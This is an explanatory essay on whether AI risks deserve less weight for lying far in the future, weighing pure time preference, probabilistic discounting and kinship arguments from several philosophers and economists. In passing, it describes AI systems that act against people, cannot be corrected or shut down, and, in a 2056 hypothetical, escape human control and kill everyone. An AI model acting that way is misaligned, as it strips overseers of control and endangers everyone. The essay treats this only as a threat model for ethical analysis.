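# Should AI risks count for less because they lie far in the future?

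## What does it mean to discount an AI risk for being distant?

Discounting a risk for being distant means giving it less weight because it would occur later. For artificial intelligence (AI), the usual argument is that machines capable of endangering humanity are decades or centuries away, so the danger deserves little concern today. This argument is nearly as old as the electronic computer. It resembles an ordinary practice in economics and public policy, where analysts reduce future costs and benefits by a fixed percentage for each year of delay.

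"AI risk" in this debate means harm on a very large scale. One example is loss of control, in which AI systems act against people's interests and nobody can correct them or shut them down. Another is catastrophic misuse, such as a group using AI to build a weapon capable of mass killing. A third is a lasting concentration of power, in which a government or company uses AI to watch and coerce everyone else and no one can later remove it from power. Any of these could amount to an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Extinction is an absorbing state, meaning that it cannot be reversed. AI also causes harms such as job losses and biased software, but these are already happening, so the argument from distance barely applies to them.

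How far off the larger harms are depends on when AI reaches a particular level of capability. A forecast of when that will happen is called an AI timeline, and a careful forecaster gives it as a probability distribution over dates rather than a single year.

### Turing, Ng and Russell

In a radio talk, the mathematician Alan Turing asked where people would stand if a machine came to think more intelligently than they do. The BBC's Third Programme broadcast the talk on 15 May 1951, according to the Turing archive's entry for the typescript, *Can digital computers think?* (1951). Turing compared the prospect of more intelligent machines with the possibility that the pig or the rat might supersede humanity, which he said nobody worries about because people feel it would take several million years. He thought the danger from machines was much closer. If it came at all, it would almost certainly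 come within the next thousand years, which made it "remote but not astronomically remote" and a reasonable cause for anxiety.

Turing thought distance mattered only when it was huge, and he didn't say how distant a risk must be before it is reasonable to neglect it. His example of pigs or rats overtaking humans also mixes distance with improbability. People have lived beside these animals for a very long time without seeing them grow much cleverer, which is evidence that they may never overtake us.

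Andrew Ng drew the opposite conclusion about machines. In March 2016, when he was chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, he told a San Francisco conference that "worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars" (Higginbotham, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, 2016). He repeated the comparison at Stanford a year later, adding that he saw no clear path to sentient AI and that it might take hundreds or thousands of years (Stanford Graduate School of Business, *Andrew Ng*, 2017).

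Ng gives a longer version of the comparison in a press report that someone copied into a forum post, *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI is short for "unfriendly AI"). He imagines a colonized Mars, hundreds of years from now, where pollution is killing people. He grants that this would be a pressing problem for people living then, but says nobody can usefully work on it yet. He says the same of AI that turns evil, which is "just so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that".

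In 2019 the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, answered Ng with an analogy. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, governments would start an emergency project at once rather than wait until 2068, because no one could tell in advance how long a defence would take to develop. Russell's general point is that the right time to start depends on both the date of the harm and the time needed to develop a solution. If the defence takes 40 years, work has to begin by 2029. If it might take 10 years or 60, waiting is risky.

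Russell also thought that the Mars comparison gets much of its force from an irrelevant intuition that people are very unlikely to try moving billions of humans to Mars. But people are already spending enormous resources on making AI systems more capable. He suggested comparing this effort to a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what the settlers would breathe.

Russell's asteroid analogy shows that a late date is not by itself a reason to wait, but it is less effective against Ng's actual complaint. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's orbit, name the year of impact and say that a defence must keep it from hitting the Earth. Nobody can make comparable predictions about AI with similar confidence. Russell therefore also needs to claim that useful work can begin today, and this is where he and Ng disagree most sharply. The work he proposes is to replace what he calls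 the standard model of AI, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective that people have specified.

Ng has since turned to questioning whether the danger is plausible, an objection that would apply whatever its date. In September 2026 he dismissed fears of human extinction as closer to science fiction than to science, according to NDTV's *Much More Science Fiction Than Science*. Soon afterwards, in New Delhi, he compared AI with aircraft, which engineers made safe by repeatedly finding and fixing faults, and said the AI industry was now in the middle of that process. NDTV Profit's account of the talk, *A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make* (2026), also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. The premise that the danger is far off is therefore also in dispute.

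### How often people use the argument

*Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) offers some evidence on how common the argument is. The study began with 463 transcripts, dating from 2018 to April 2025, of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview programme that has featured many AI researchers and technology executives. One language model split each transcript into topics. Two other models separately summarized what each guest said about AI and reconstructed the guest's reasoning as a chain of premises leading to a conclusion, adding any unstated premises the conclusion needed. The first model then compared the two reconstructions and settled on a final version. This produced 1,130 conclusions about the risks and effects of AI.

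In a September 2026 revision, Truong and colleagues catalogued arguments about existential risk, based on 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. One entry, "Distant timeline reduces AI risk urgency", covers two chains of reasoning from two speakers, about 2 percent of the 101 chains in the optimistic entries.

That figure probably understates the role of distance. Five speakers ranked other catastrophes above an AI takeover, which the catalogue entry describes as speculative, distant or physically constrained. Four more held that present harms are concrete while an AI catastrophe is speculative or far away. The most common related argument came from ten speakers, who saw no credible near-term path to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and concluded that catastrophe was neither imminent nor credible. Each entry summarizes several people's reasoning, so its wording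 may not fit every speaker.

The steps of the "distant timeline" entry are worth spelling out:

1. Human-level AI is far off, or its date is highly uncertain, because it needs major breakthroughs.
2. If the risk is centuries away, action today will probably not change the outcome, and later people will be better placed to act.
3. Severe threats and ethical problems exist already.
4. So the existential risk from AI should not dominate present priorities.

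No one in this chain claims that a catastrophe would be less bad for happening in a later century. The first version of the study gives similar evidence. Truong and colleagues paired optimists with pessimists about extinction and looked for the earliest premise on which each pair disagreed. Among the 1,072 disagreeing pairs, that premise was moral in only 1.2 percent, although moral premises made up about 15 percent of the reasoning. It was a claim about cause and effect in 37 percent and a forecast in 27 percent.

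This evidence is only suggestive. The guests on one podcast do not represent the public, or even AI researchers. Speakers also left more than 90 percent of their moral premises unstated, so the models had to infer them. A listener cannot easily tell whether a speaker gives later harms full weight or has never thought about how to weigh them.

### The discounting formula

Discounting in the strict sense is a calculation:

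weighted harm = probability × size × discount factor

discount factor = 1 / (1 + *r*)^*t*

The probability is the chance that the harm happens, and the size is how bad it would be, in deaths, money or some other unit. The letter *t* is the number of years until the harm, and *r* is the discount rate, the percentage by which the weight of a cost or benefit falls for each year it lies in the future. The discount factor is the weight left after discounting. If the rate is zero, the factor is 1 at every date, and distance affects the result only through the probability and the size.

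| Discount rate | 20 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 3 percent | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| 5 percent | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.008 |

Without discounting, a 10 percent chance of a disaster 50 years from now that would kill a million people counts as 100,000 expected deaths. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year it counts as about 61,000, at 3 percent as about 23,000 and at 5 percent as about 9,000. Small differences in the rate matter because the reduction compounds. The weight halves roughly every 70 years at 1 percent, every 23 years at 3 percent and every 14 years at 5 percent. Turing cannot have had this kind of discounting in mind, since even at 1 percent a harm at the far end of his millennium would keep only about 0.00005 of its weight.

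An economist may choose a positive discount rate for several reasons, including that money invested today earns a return and that future people may be richer. Pure time preference is narrower and means giving a harm or benefit less weight only because it comes later, with its size and probability unchanged. Probabilistic discounting means giving a predicted harm less weight because it is less likely to happen, whatever its date. In the formula, probabilistic discounting belongs in the first term and pure time preference in the last.

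A hazard rate is easy to confuse with a discount rate because the two can produce nearly identical numbers. A hazard rate is the probability that an event, such as extinction, happens in a given year if it has not happened before. A discount rate describes how much less somebody cares about an outcome for each year it is delayed. If civilization faced a constant hazard rate of 1 percent a year, its chance of lasting 50 years would be 0.99 to the 50th power, or 0.605. A discount rate of 1 percent a year would multiply the weight given to an outcome 50 years away by 0.608.

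### Three questions in one phrase

Someone who sets an AI risk aside because "it is far off" may be answering any of these questions:

1. Is the prediction less likely to be true?
2. Would the harm matter less if it came true?
3. Would acting now help less?

The first question is a factual one about the future and about forecasters. Forecast noise may increase with the forecast horizon, which is the time between making a forecast and the date it is about. Noise is the random part of forecast error, and statisticians measure it by its variance after removing any systematic bias. The second question is moral, and we can't settle it by checking past forecasts. The philosopher Derek Parfit insisted on separating the two questions in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*.

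A person can consistently think that a distant risk is less likely without thinking that its harm matters less. Suppose Maria gives an AI-assisted coup that would install a permanent dictatorship a 4 percent chance of happening five years from now, but only a 1 percent chance fifty years from now, because she expects governments to have built defences by then. She also thinks that people living under the dictatorship would suffer just as much at either date, so she multiplies the harm by 1 rather than reducing it for distance. If the harm is 100 units, the later coup has a weight of 0.01 × 100 × 1 = 1 unit.

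Tom disagrees with her on both points. He thinks the later coup is just as likely as the earlier one, at 4 percent, but he has a pure time preference of 3 percent a year. His weight for the later coup is 0.04 × 100 × 0.23, or about 0.9 units. He and Maria would give it almost the same priority, so a listener might think they agree.

New evidence would affect their weights differently. If Maria learned that the defences she was counting on would never be built, she would raise her probability to 4 percent, and her weight for the later coup would rise to 4 units. Tom never relied on those defences, so his weight would stay at 0.9. Only a moral argument about whether later victims count for less could change his discount.

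The third question is about what people can do about a harm, and its answer can be yes even when the harm keeps its full weight. Much depends on persistence, which is how long an action's effect lasts before later events cancel it. Suppose a law passed today would halve the chance of the later coup if it were still in force in fifty years, but has only a one-in-ten chance of lasting that long. By Maria's original figures, the coup still weighs 1 unit, but passing the law removes only 0.05 units of expected harm. She might reasonably spend her effort elsewhere, as Ng recommended with his example of a polluted Mars, without believing that the victims of a later dictatorship matter less than those of an earlier one.

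## Does a harm matter less because it happens later?

Tom, in the earlier example, gave a coup fifty years away less than a quarter of its full weight purely because of its date. Most moral philosophers would call this a mistake. The date of an injury doesn't change how much it hurts, and the century a person lives in doesn't affect whether she deserves help or how badly she needs it. The philosopher Simon Caney compares discriminating against people because of when they live to discriminating against them because of their race, gender or class.

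Lloyd's *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations* (2021) lists philosophers who reject pure time preference, from Henry Sidgwick in 1907 to Toby Ord in 2020. Frank Ramsey, whose 1928 paper on saving is the origin of the modern economics of discounting, called the practice "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on "the weakness of the imagination". Ramsey may not have fully believed this. Beard and Kaczmarek's *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference* quotes another passage, published in 1931, where he admits to seeing time in perspective, as he does space. He writes that the world will one day cool and everything will die, but that the present value of that event "at compound discount is almost nothing".

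Defenders of time preference disagree about what they are discounting, so a test case helps. Suppose that AI systems escape human control in 2056, thirty years from now, and kill everyone. At the current death rate of about 0.8 percent a year, nearly four-fifths of the people alive today would still be alive then. At Tom's discount rate of 3 percent a year, their deaths would count for only 0.41 times as much as deaths today, and Tom himself might be among them. A person killed in 2056 would have had thirty more years of life than a person killed today, but that makes the harm itself smaller and doesn't change the discount factor.

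### A billion deaths, and a discount per yard

Parfit argued against the discount rate by applying it to deaths centuries away, caused by radiation escaping from a nuclear site. At 5 percent a year, he wrote, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 400 years. His figure is slightly off. With annual compounding, 400 years at 5 percent reduces the weight of a death by a factor of about 299 million, and it takes about 425 years to reach a billion. But his argument also works with the smaller number, since hardly anyone thinks preventing one death is more important than preventing 200 million later ones. Someone might think the later leak is less dangerous because medicine will have improved, but that is a claim about how likely the deaths are.

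Parfit also compared distance in time with distance in space. Nobody thinks it is acceptable to care less about the effects of our actions "at a rate of *n* percent per yard". Even at a thousandth of 1 percent per yard, a death 100 miles away would count for about a sixth as much as a death next door, and a death 500 miles away for less than a six-thousandth.

Distance in space roughly tracks things that matter morally, since people tend to live near their families and fellow citizens, to whom they have special obligations. Parfit argued that no one takes this as a reason to count a harm for less with each yard of distance. If a nearby person has a stronger claim on someone because she is his daughter, we can cite that relationship directly. He thought we should treat time the same way and judge separately each fact that goes with a later date.

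### What impatience shows

Economists who use a positive rate often appeal to how people behave. They commonly write the discount rate for future consumption as

*r* = δ + η*g*

where *g* is the growth rate of consumption, η measures how much less an extra dollar is worth to someone richer, and δ (delta) is the rate of pure time preference. Mogensen (2019), in *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿*, describes how much depended on these numbers in a famous dispute about how fast the world should cut its greenhouse gas emissions. William Nordhaus set δ at 1.5 percent. Nicholas Stern allowed only 0.1 percent, which was his estimate of the yearly hazard rate of human extinction and so was not a pure time preference at all. After a century, a harm keeps 0.23 of its weight at Nordhaus's rate and 0.90 at Stern's.

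Nordhaus complained that Stern's near-zero rate of pure time preference came from the British utilitarian tradition. As Mogensen points out, opponents of utilitarianism reject pure time preference too. John Rawls, probably the best-known critic of utilitarianism in the twentieth century, wrote that there were no grounds for pure time preference.

According to Beard and Kaczmarek, the evidence about behaviour is supposed to come from interest rates. A society's long-term interest rate depends on its marginal saver, the person for whom saving and borrowing are equally attractive. If that person is impatient, the rate will reflect it. But the rate does not reveal δ directly, because someone who turns down a 3 percent return may be impatient, or may expect to be richer later and need the money less.

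Even if we could measure her impatience cleanly, we would learn only how she trades her own present against her own future. She may also be making a mistake. The economist Arthur Pigou thought that impatient people had a defective "telescopic faculty", and Lloyd cites experiments in which people imagined a future pleasure or pain as less intense than the same event happening now. Private impatience is also not a good guide to how people treat others. Lloyd describes one survey in which more impatient respondents were less inclined to discount the later effects of public policies, and another that found no link between personal impatience and support for four policies aimed at the future.

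The Marginal Revolution blog post *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible* (2019) gives a principled reason for treating discounting within a life differently from discounting between generations. Some utilitarians think that what matters is satisfying people's preferences, whether or not anyone can justify them. A basketball fan can't really justify caring about the Knicks at all, so it would be odd to dismiss her preference only because she would rather they won in 2022 than in 2030. This reasoning gives some weight to a person's impatience about her own life, but not to a trade between generations, because different people gain and lose, and no single person's preference covers both sides.

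The catastrophe in 2056 falls between these cases. A thirty-year-old who would rather enjoy herself now than reduce her chance of dying at sixty is trading one part of her life for another, and other people have some reason to respect her choice. But she can't accept the same risk on behalf of her neighbour's child.

Surveys that ask about other people's lives come closer to the moral question, though the answers depend heavily on the wording. Lloyd discusses a 2003 survey by Shane Frederick that critics of discounting often cite. In it, 64 percent of respondents said that a death from pollution next year and a death from pollution 100 years from now were equally bad. In another question, 80 percent chose saving 100 people in each of three generations over saving 300 people in the present generation.

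Other questions in the same survey suggest the opposite. The median respondent judged saving 324 lives 100 years from now to be as good as saving 100 lives this year, which implies a discount of about 1.2 percent a year. And 54 percent preferred saving 100 people now and 50 in 25 years to saving 55 now and 105 in 25 years, even though their choice would save ten fewer people. Frederick himself suspected that respondents take the offer of such a trade as a hint that they ought to discount, and that some might doubt that anyone would really save the later lives.

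Some writers argue that if most voters care less about later people, a democratic government should discount later harms on the voters' behalf, and that refusing would be paternalistic. Parfit replied that this confuses two questions. The first is whether a community is morally justified in caring less about later effects. The second is whether its government should override the community if the community believes it is justified. A belief in democracy helps answer only the second, since a majority can be wrong. For example, if most voters wanted to start an aggressive war and cared nothing for the foreigners it would kill, their votes would not make their indifference right.

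### How much must one generation give up?

Another argument for discounting is that, without it, the present generation seems to be required to make very large sacrifices for later ones. The economist Kenneth Arrow imagined an investment that only the present generation can make and that pays every later generation a small return forever. If later people count fully and the generations never end, the total benefit outweighs almost any present cost. Arrow calculated that the best savings rate would be at least two-thirds of income, and called this an "incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation".

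Parfit thought that people who defend a discount rate as a way to limit sacrifice misdescribe their own belief. In his view, they really believe that no generation has to sacrifice more than a certain amount for later ones, not that benefits become less important with each passing year. He thought they should therefore limit sacrifice directly, because a discount rate also affects many choices where sacrifice is not the issue.

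His example is a choice between preventing a minor catastrophe soon and a major one later, at the same cost. Suppose the nearer one would kill a million people ten years from now and the other would kill three million sixty years from now. Discounted at 3 percent a year, the million deaths count as about 744,000 and the three million as about 509,000, so discounting favours preventing the smaller disaster. A worry about excessive sacrifice can't justify that result, because both options require the same sacrifice from the present generation.

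Beard and Kaczmarek answer that such choices are too unlikely to matter. More often, they say, only people now living can stop the nearer catastrophe, while later generations will have their own chance to stop the later one. This may well be a good reason to deal with the nearer one first. But it depends on who can help, so Parfit could accept it without giving any later death less weight.

The worry about sacrifice is also weaker for the catastrophe in 2056. Arrow's investors would give up their income for people they will never meet, whereas most of the people now paying to make AI safe would be protecting their own lives as well.

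### Discounting for kinship

Parfit gave more weight to one other argument for discounting. Most people think they owe more to their children than to strangers, and perhaps more to their children than to their grandchildren. Since grandchildren tend to live later than children, this view might seem to support a discount rate.

Derek Parfit thought that our special concern for people close to us could justify only a limited discount on later harms. Perhaps effects on our children should concern us more than effects on our grandchildren, but he saw no good reason for the fifteenth generation to concern us more than the sixteenth, so the discount should stop growing at some point. He also thought that the discount should not apply to grave harms. In his example, a government that expects the fallout from a nuclear test to kill several people should not move the test to the Indian Ocean so that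 the dead will be foreigners.

Mogensen argues that kinship can justify a pure time preference after all. His argument has three steps:

1. Ordinary morality allows people to favour their children, and to favour more distant relatives to a lesser degree.
2. The next generation are the children of people now living, and each later generation is more distantly related to them.
3. So people now living may give each generation less weight than the one before.

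None of this implies that later people have a lower moral status. Mogensen says he cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but he doesn't think strangers have a lower status than she does or that they ought to care more about her than about other people. Philosophers call such reasons agent-relative because they depend on who is acting.

Parfit claims that special relationships make no difference when a harm is grave. Mogensen replies with a version of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Many people think she may divert it. If the person on the side track is her own child, her reasons against doing so are much stronger, and perhaps decisive. Kinship therefore seems to matter even when the harm is death. This is a good reply to Parfit, but it gives less support to a government that wants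 to move its nuclear tests, because a mother who refuses to kill her child isn't thereby entitled to kill a stranger instead.

He adds that a ban on inflicting harm may have little force for distant generations. Any large policy changes who meets whom and when they have children. In a few centuries, there may be no one alive who would have existed without the policy, and some philosophers conclude that it cannot have harmed them. That reasoning does not apply to the catastrophe in 2056, since most people who would die in it have already been born.

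Mogensen largely agrees with Parfit about the shape of the discount. Kinship adds extra concern to what we owe everybody. That extra concern can shrink towards nothing, but what we owe everybody remains, so no descendant should ever count for less than a living stranger. A constant discount rate breaks this rule. At 1.5 percent a year, a person living 500 years from now would have a weight of 1/1,710. To justify that, we would have to care more about one member of our family than about 1,710 strangers alive today, which Mogensen considers excessive "clan loyalty". He suggests that the weight should probably never fall below 1/500.

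The discount rate must therefore decline over time, and economists usually dislike declining rates because they lead to predictable changes of mind. In 2026 a government might plan to provide a larger benefit to people in 2090 rather than a smaller one to people in 2080, because both groups seem almost equally remote. By 2070 the difference between ten years and twenty would seem large, and the government might reverse its plan. Mogensen doesn't find this irrational, because the voters of 2070 will be different people with different children, and they can have different priorities from earlier voters without either group being inconsistent.

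But each person's descendants are only a small part of the future population, so kinship gives a parent in Canada no reason to prefer a stranger born in Kenya in 2060 to one born there in 2160. Mogensen responds by considering what all living people have reason to do together. Suppose that Hiroko's son, Nadezhda's daughter and a stranger named Zoya are drowning, and that the two mothers can save two of the three, but only by cooperating. Neither mother has a special reason to want both children saved, since the other's child is a stranger to her, but together they have most reason to save their two children. Similarly, all living people acting together may have reason to favour the next generation, because every member of it will be the child of someone among them. Mogensen thinks this applies to problems that need international coordination, including risks from AI.

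But discounting for kinship would barely reduce the weight given to the catastrophe in 2056. The discount depends on how closely people are related rather than on when the harm happens, and a girl who is five today will be just as closely related to her parents when she is thirty-five. Most people in danger belong to the present generation, and most of the rest will be its children and grandchildren. Mogensen thinks that people may put their own welfare above that of their descendants, but not that they must.

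### Robust temporalism

Lloyd's version applies even to people who are already alive, because he measures the time between the choice and the harm. His view, Robust Temporalism, holds that being close in time always strengthens certain duties, including the duty to save lives, and that we must sometimes save fewer people sooner rather than more people later.

Lloyd's main example is a woman who will spend the rest of her life in a military bunker with two missile launchers. One will fire in five days and kill all 5,000 people in a town. The other will fire in seventy years and kill all 6,000 people in a different town. She can disable only one. Lloyd reports that many people he has asked think she should save the first town. Any constant discount rate above about 0.26 percent a year would produce that answer, so it doesn't require much discounting. His report is fairly weak evidence because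 it comes from conversations rather than a survey.

Ramsey would presumably have blamed their answer on a lack of imagination. Lloyd therefore asks people to suppose that society and technology will hardly change in seventy years, so that both towns are equally easy to picture. Many people still choose the first town.

To explain why closeness in time might matter, Lloyd compares it to friendship or shared nationality, which many philosophers think create special obligations. He says everyone has a region of moral concern, made up of all the events that the laws of nature allow them to affect. The woman in the bunker and the people of the first town can both affect many events of the next seventy years. The people who will be in danger in the second town can't, because those events will already have happened by their time. Lloyd thinks the woman therefore shares a moral burden with the first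 town that she doesn't share with the second, and that this strengthens her duty to the first.

This theory gives him an answer to Parfit's discount per yard. Suppose someone could save one of two people who will otherwise die at the same moment, one next door to her and one in Australia. She can now affect anything that either person could affect after that moment, and the regions they could affect are equally large. She therefore shares as much with the Australian as with her neighbour, and has no reason to discount by distance in space.

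The weak point is the idea of sharing a region. Lloyd admits that he doesn't yet know how to define the degree of overlap. If it means the proportion of the future that two people can both affect, and the future lasts for billions of years, then seventy years makes almost no difference. Beard and Kaczmarek also doubt that a merely possible burden could bring people closer. People alive today might have owned slaves and so owed them reparations, a duty that people born later could not share. Beard and Kaczmarek say it would be absurd for us to owe each other more because we might have been partners in a crime. The theory also doesn't cover victims who have no duties of their own, such as animals.

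Lloyd's discount levels off at some weight above zero. If the weight kept shrinking towards zero, there would be some date after which saving a billion people mattered less than saving one person today, which he finds "extremely implausible". The discount also has to level off because we have a general duty to save people, however remote they are. Like Mogensen, he therefore has to accept predictable changes of mind, but he thinks ordinary relationships already produce them. Suppose a man who wants to set up a charitable foundation is married to an archaeologist. A reliable oracle tells him that she will die in a few decades and that he will then marry a cancer researcher. He has a reason today to tie the foundation's money permanently to his wife's museum, even though he knows he will later have a strong reason to spend it on cancer research.

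A supporter of Robust Temporalism has to give deaths in 2056 less weight than the same number of deaths this year, even though most of the victims are alive now. Lloyd doesn't say how steeply the weight falls with time, but his verdict about the bunker requires the weight of a life to be below 0.83 after seventy years. If it fell to that level at a constant rate, it would be 0.92 after thirty. At that weight, preventing billions of deaths in 2056 would still matter far more than preventing a much smaller disaster now.

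The floor matters more for people in the very remote future. Lloyd considers a donor with $3,500, which would save about one life now through the Against Malaria Foundation. On the most optimistic estimate he cites, spending the same money to reduce the risk of extinction from biotechnology would add 500 future lives on average. Most of those people would live so far in the future that their weight would be close to the floor. If the floor is clearly below 1/500, the donor should give to the malaria charity.

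### Who else can help?

Beard and Kaczmarek defend time preference by combining several of these considerations. They think these are connected because causes work only forward in time. Only people alive now can help people alive now, but both we and those who live after us can help people in the future.

Beard and Kaczmarek illustrate this with a mining disaster. Injured miners are trapped in two shafts, and a narrow tunnel lets rescuers pass from shaft A to shaft B but not back. You are in shaft A and can save one person in either shaft. Everyone's life is equally valuable, but the victims in shaft B can get help from both shafts, while those in shaft A can get help only from people already there. If all the rescuers treated all the victims alike, the victims in shaft B would receive more care. Beard and Kaczmarek hold that everyone should receive an equal amount of care, which doesn't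 require each helper to care equally about everyone, so they conclude that you should give priority to the victims in shaft A.

Beard and Kaczmarek also think it is unfair to give people a job simply because they can do it most easily. A miner climbing out of a shaft may be able to free the people she passes more easily than anyone on the surface could, but she can still expect others to come down and share the work. People living now are in a similar position because their investments have a long time to grow. As a rough test, Beard and Kaczmarek suggest it is fair to ask the present generation to pay for a project if its later benefits are worth more than the same money would have earned at the long-term rate of interest. At 3 percent, a project costing $1 billion today would have to produce benefits worth more than about $2.4 billion in 2056.

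The miners example shows that we should sometimes help certain people first, but it doesn't show that anyone's death matters less. If you learned that nobody in shaft B was going to help, you would have much less reason to favour shaft A. Beard and Kaczmarek recognize this as an important challenge and leave it for later work.

Their reasoning makes little difference to the catastrophe in 2056. People born in the next few years could help prevent it, but most of the people who could do so are already alive, and so are most of the potential victims. After an extinction, no later generation would be left to share the work. Beard and Kaczmarek also discuss the view that saving an existing person is more important than creating a new one who would be just as happy, which would strengthen the case for protecting people who are already alive.

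They conclude that a pure time preference only slightly weakens the case for preventing existential catastrophes, but does much more to weaken the case for making huge sacrifices to bring a vast future population into existence sooner. How far they are right depends on the rate. At a constant 3 percent a year, a catastrophe 200 years away would keep less than 0.3 percent of its weight, which is a large reduction. Their conclusion is more plausible for an extinction in 2056. At the same rate, if humanity would otherwise have continued forever at today's level of wellbeing, everything it would lose from that year onwards would still be worth about fourteen years of the wellbeing of everyone now alive.

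## Should a later harm count for less because it is less likely to happen?

A later harm should count for less if it really is less likely. Deaths that never happen don't matter, so someone who thinks one disaster is half as likely as another of the same size should give it half the weight. Even firm opponents of pure time preference accept discounting for probability. But this usually doesn't justify a constant annual discount rate, because the probability of a harm rarely falls by the same percentage every year.

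Someone very optimistic might think that Parfit's radiation leak is a billion times less likely to kill people if it happens in 400 years than if it happens next year, because somebody will have found a countermeasure by then. That would be a good reason to ignore the later leak, but the optimist would have to defend that probability with evidence about medicine rather than derive it from a 5 percent discount rate.

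Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that doctors will find a complete cure within 50 years and a 20 percent chance that no cure is possible. A leak in year 50 or year 400 is then a fifth as likely to kill people as a leak today. A constant discount rate of about 3.3 percent a year gives the right weight, 0.2, to deaths in year 50, but it reduces the weight of deaths in year 400 to less than 0.000003, when it should still be 0.2.

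Some predictions are more likely to come true if they allow more time. The chance that people will build a machine more intelligent than themselves by 2100 can't be lower than the chance that they will do so by 2050.

### What would count as a cure for AI?

For AI, the countermeasure might be a reliable way to check what a system is trying to do, or a treaty that lets inspectors into every large data centre. Someone who expects dangerous AI in 2080 rather than 2030 can reasonably think it less likely to end in disaster, because researchers and governments would have fifty more years to prepare.

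But AI systems become more capable while researchers look for ways to control them, whereas radiation does not become more dangerous while doctors look for a remedy. A method that works on one generation of AI systems may also fail on the next. We can therefore conclude little from the date of a possible harm unless we also know whether researchers are likely to find a defence before then.

The defence also depends on somebody working on the problem. If all governments neglect it because they expect a solution by 2080, there may be none by then, and they will have been wrong to discount the risk.

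Parfit described a similar mistake about compensation. Suppose a policy will cause genetic deformities, and the government plans to compensate the victims. Compensating someone in twenty years costs less than compensating someone next year, because the government can invest a small sum now and let it grow. This gives the government a reason to worry less about the later deformities. The reason disappears if the government never pays, perhaps because nobody can tell which deformities the policy caused. But officials who had expressed that reason as a discount rate might keep discounting without noticing that it no longer applied. Officials could make the same mistake with AI if they discounted a later risk because they expected better safety methods, and kept discounting it after they stopped funding the research.

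### Events that make a policy irrelevant

In *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, Mintz-Woo (2019) defends a positive discount rate on future welfare based on probability rather than time preference. His discount factor is the probability that a policy will still make its intended difference at a given date.

He has in mind the economic models that governments use to compare climate policies. These models leave many things out, such as the chance that an asteroid will kill everyone in 2070. If that happened, it would make no difference afterwards whether a government had built sea walls. Mintz-Woo allows analysts to discount for an event if it meets two conditions:

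1. The event comes from outside the model, so its probability does not depend on the policy.
2. After the event, the future has the same value whichever policy people chose.

Simple algebra justifies this. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that such an event will have happened by 2100, and that the world after it has value *x* under either policy. If the event has not happened, policies A and B would produce worlds worth *a* and *b* in that year. The expected value of A is 0.9*a* + 0.1*x*, and the expected value of B is 0.9*b* + 0.1*x*. The difference is 0.9(*a* − *b*), so the analyst can compare the policies without knowing *x*.

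The philosopher John Broome thinks analysts should list the possible scenarios and give each a probability and a value. Mintz-Woo agrees that this would be ideal, but it would require analysts to put a value on human extinction, which is very hard. His main reply to Broome is that his own method doesn't require them to do this.

Parfit complained that a discount rate based on probability misstates our moral view, because it makes later harms seem less important rather than less likely. Mintz-Woo answers with a coin toss that pays £10 for heads and nothing for tails. The bet is worth £5 today, although nobody will receive £5. Similarly, an analyst who gives a later person's welfare a weight of 0.9 need not think that she is worth nine-tenths of a person. This is a fair reply as long as the analyst remembers that the 0.9 is a probability. The reply does not answer Parfit's other complaint,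 that probabilities don't fall at a constant rate. Mintz-Woo recognizes that they need not, and treats his constant rate as an approximation for models that mostly stop at 2100.

His own estimate of the rate is low, at 0.12 percent a year. He adopts Stern's 0.1 percent for extinction from causes other than climate change, then adds 0.01 percent for the chance that humanity moves to other planets and 0.01 percent for the chance that people stay on Earth but live sealed off from the climate, such as under domes. At this rate, a benefit a century from now counts for 89 percent as much as the same benefit today.

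Advanced AI may also be an event of this kind, depending on the policy. If AI killed everyone, sea walls would make no difference afterwards, so a climate analyst could discount for that risk. If AI only made people much richer, it would fail the second condition, because a flooded city would still be a loss in a rich world. Mintz-Woo excludes a plague for a similar reason, since the number of deaths would depend on the size of the population, which earlier climate policy may have affected.

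Mintz-Woo also considers AI that frees people from environmental limits, for example by copying their minds onto computers. He gives this a negligible probability, although he mentions surveys in which experts gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by a date between 2035 and 2050. He distrusts such surveys because people have tended to predict that AI is 15 to 25 years away, whenever they were asked. That poor record makes the date of AI's arrival uncertain, but it doesn't justify near certainty that AI won't arrive. If a planner thought there was a 20 percent chance that AI would make a climate project irrelevant within 50 years, the project's benefits in year 50 would have a weight of 0.75 rather than 0.94. This is equivalent to a discount rate of about 0.57 percent a year, nearly five times Mintz-Woo's figure.

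An AI catastrophe fails both conditions when a policy is meant to prevent it. A government that requires safety tests is trying to make such a catastrophe less likely, and the tests might also make it less severe. If the government discounted the tests' benefits by the chance of an AI catastrophe, it would be treating that chance as fixed, even though the tests are meant to reduce it. It can still discount for other events that would make the tests useless, such as a nuclear war that killed everyone first or a new type of AI that the tests couldn't assess, as long as it checks that the tests wouldn't affect the chance of those events.

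### Discounting for survival

The most familiar reason to discount a later harm for probability is that humanity may go extinct before it can happen. If the chance of extinction is *h* every year, the weight given to any harm that depends on people being alive in year *t* has to be multiplied by (1 − *h*)^*t*, the chance that humanity survives that long.

The chance that something else causes human extinction first makes little difference to the catastrophe in 2056. If other causes of extinction had a combined hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, humanity would have a 97 percent chance of surviving them until 2056. Even at 1 percent a year, the chance would be 74 percent. Someone whose estimate of the AI catastrophe's probability already allows for these other causes should not reduce it again.

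How much to discount a harm in the remote future for being less likely to happen depends almost entirely on whether the hazard stays high. Suppose the hazard is 1 percent a year for the next 50 years. After that, it could stay at 1 percent forever or fall to 0.01 percent.

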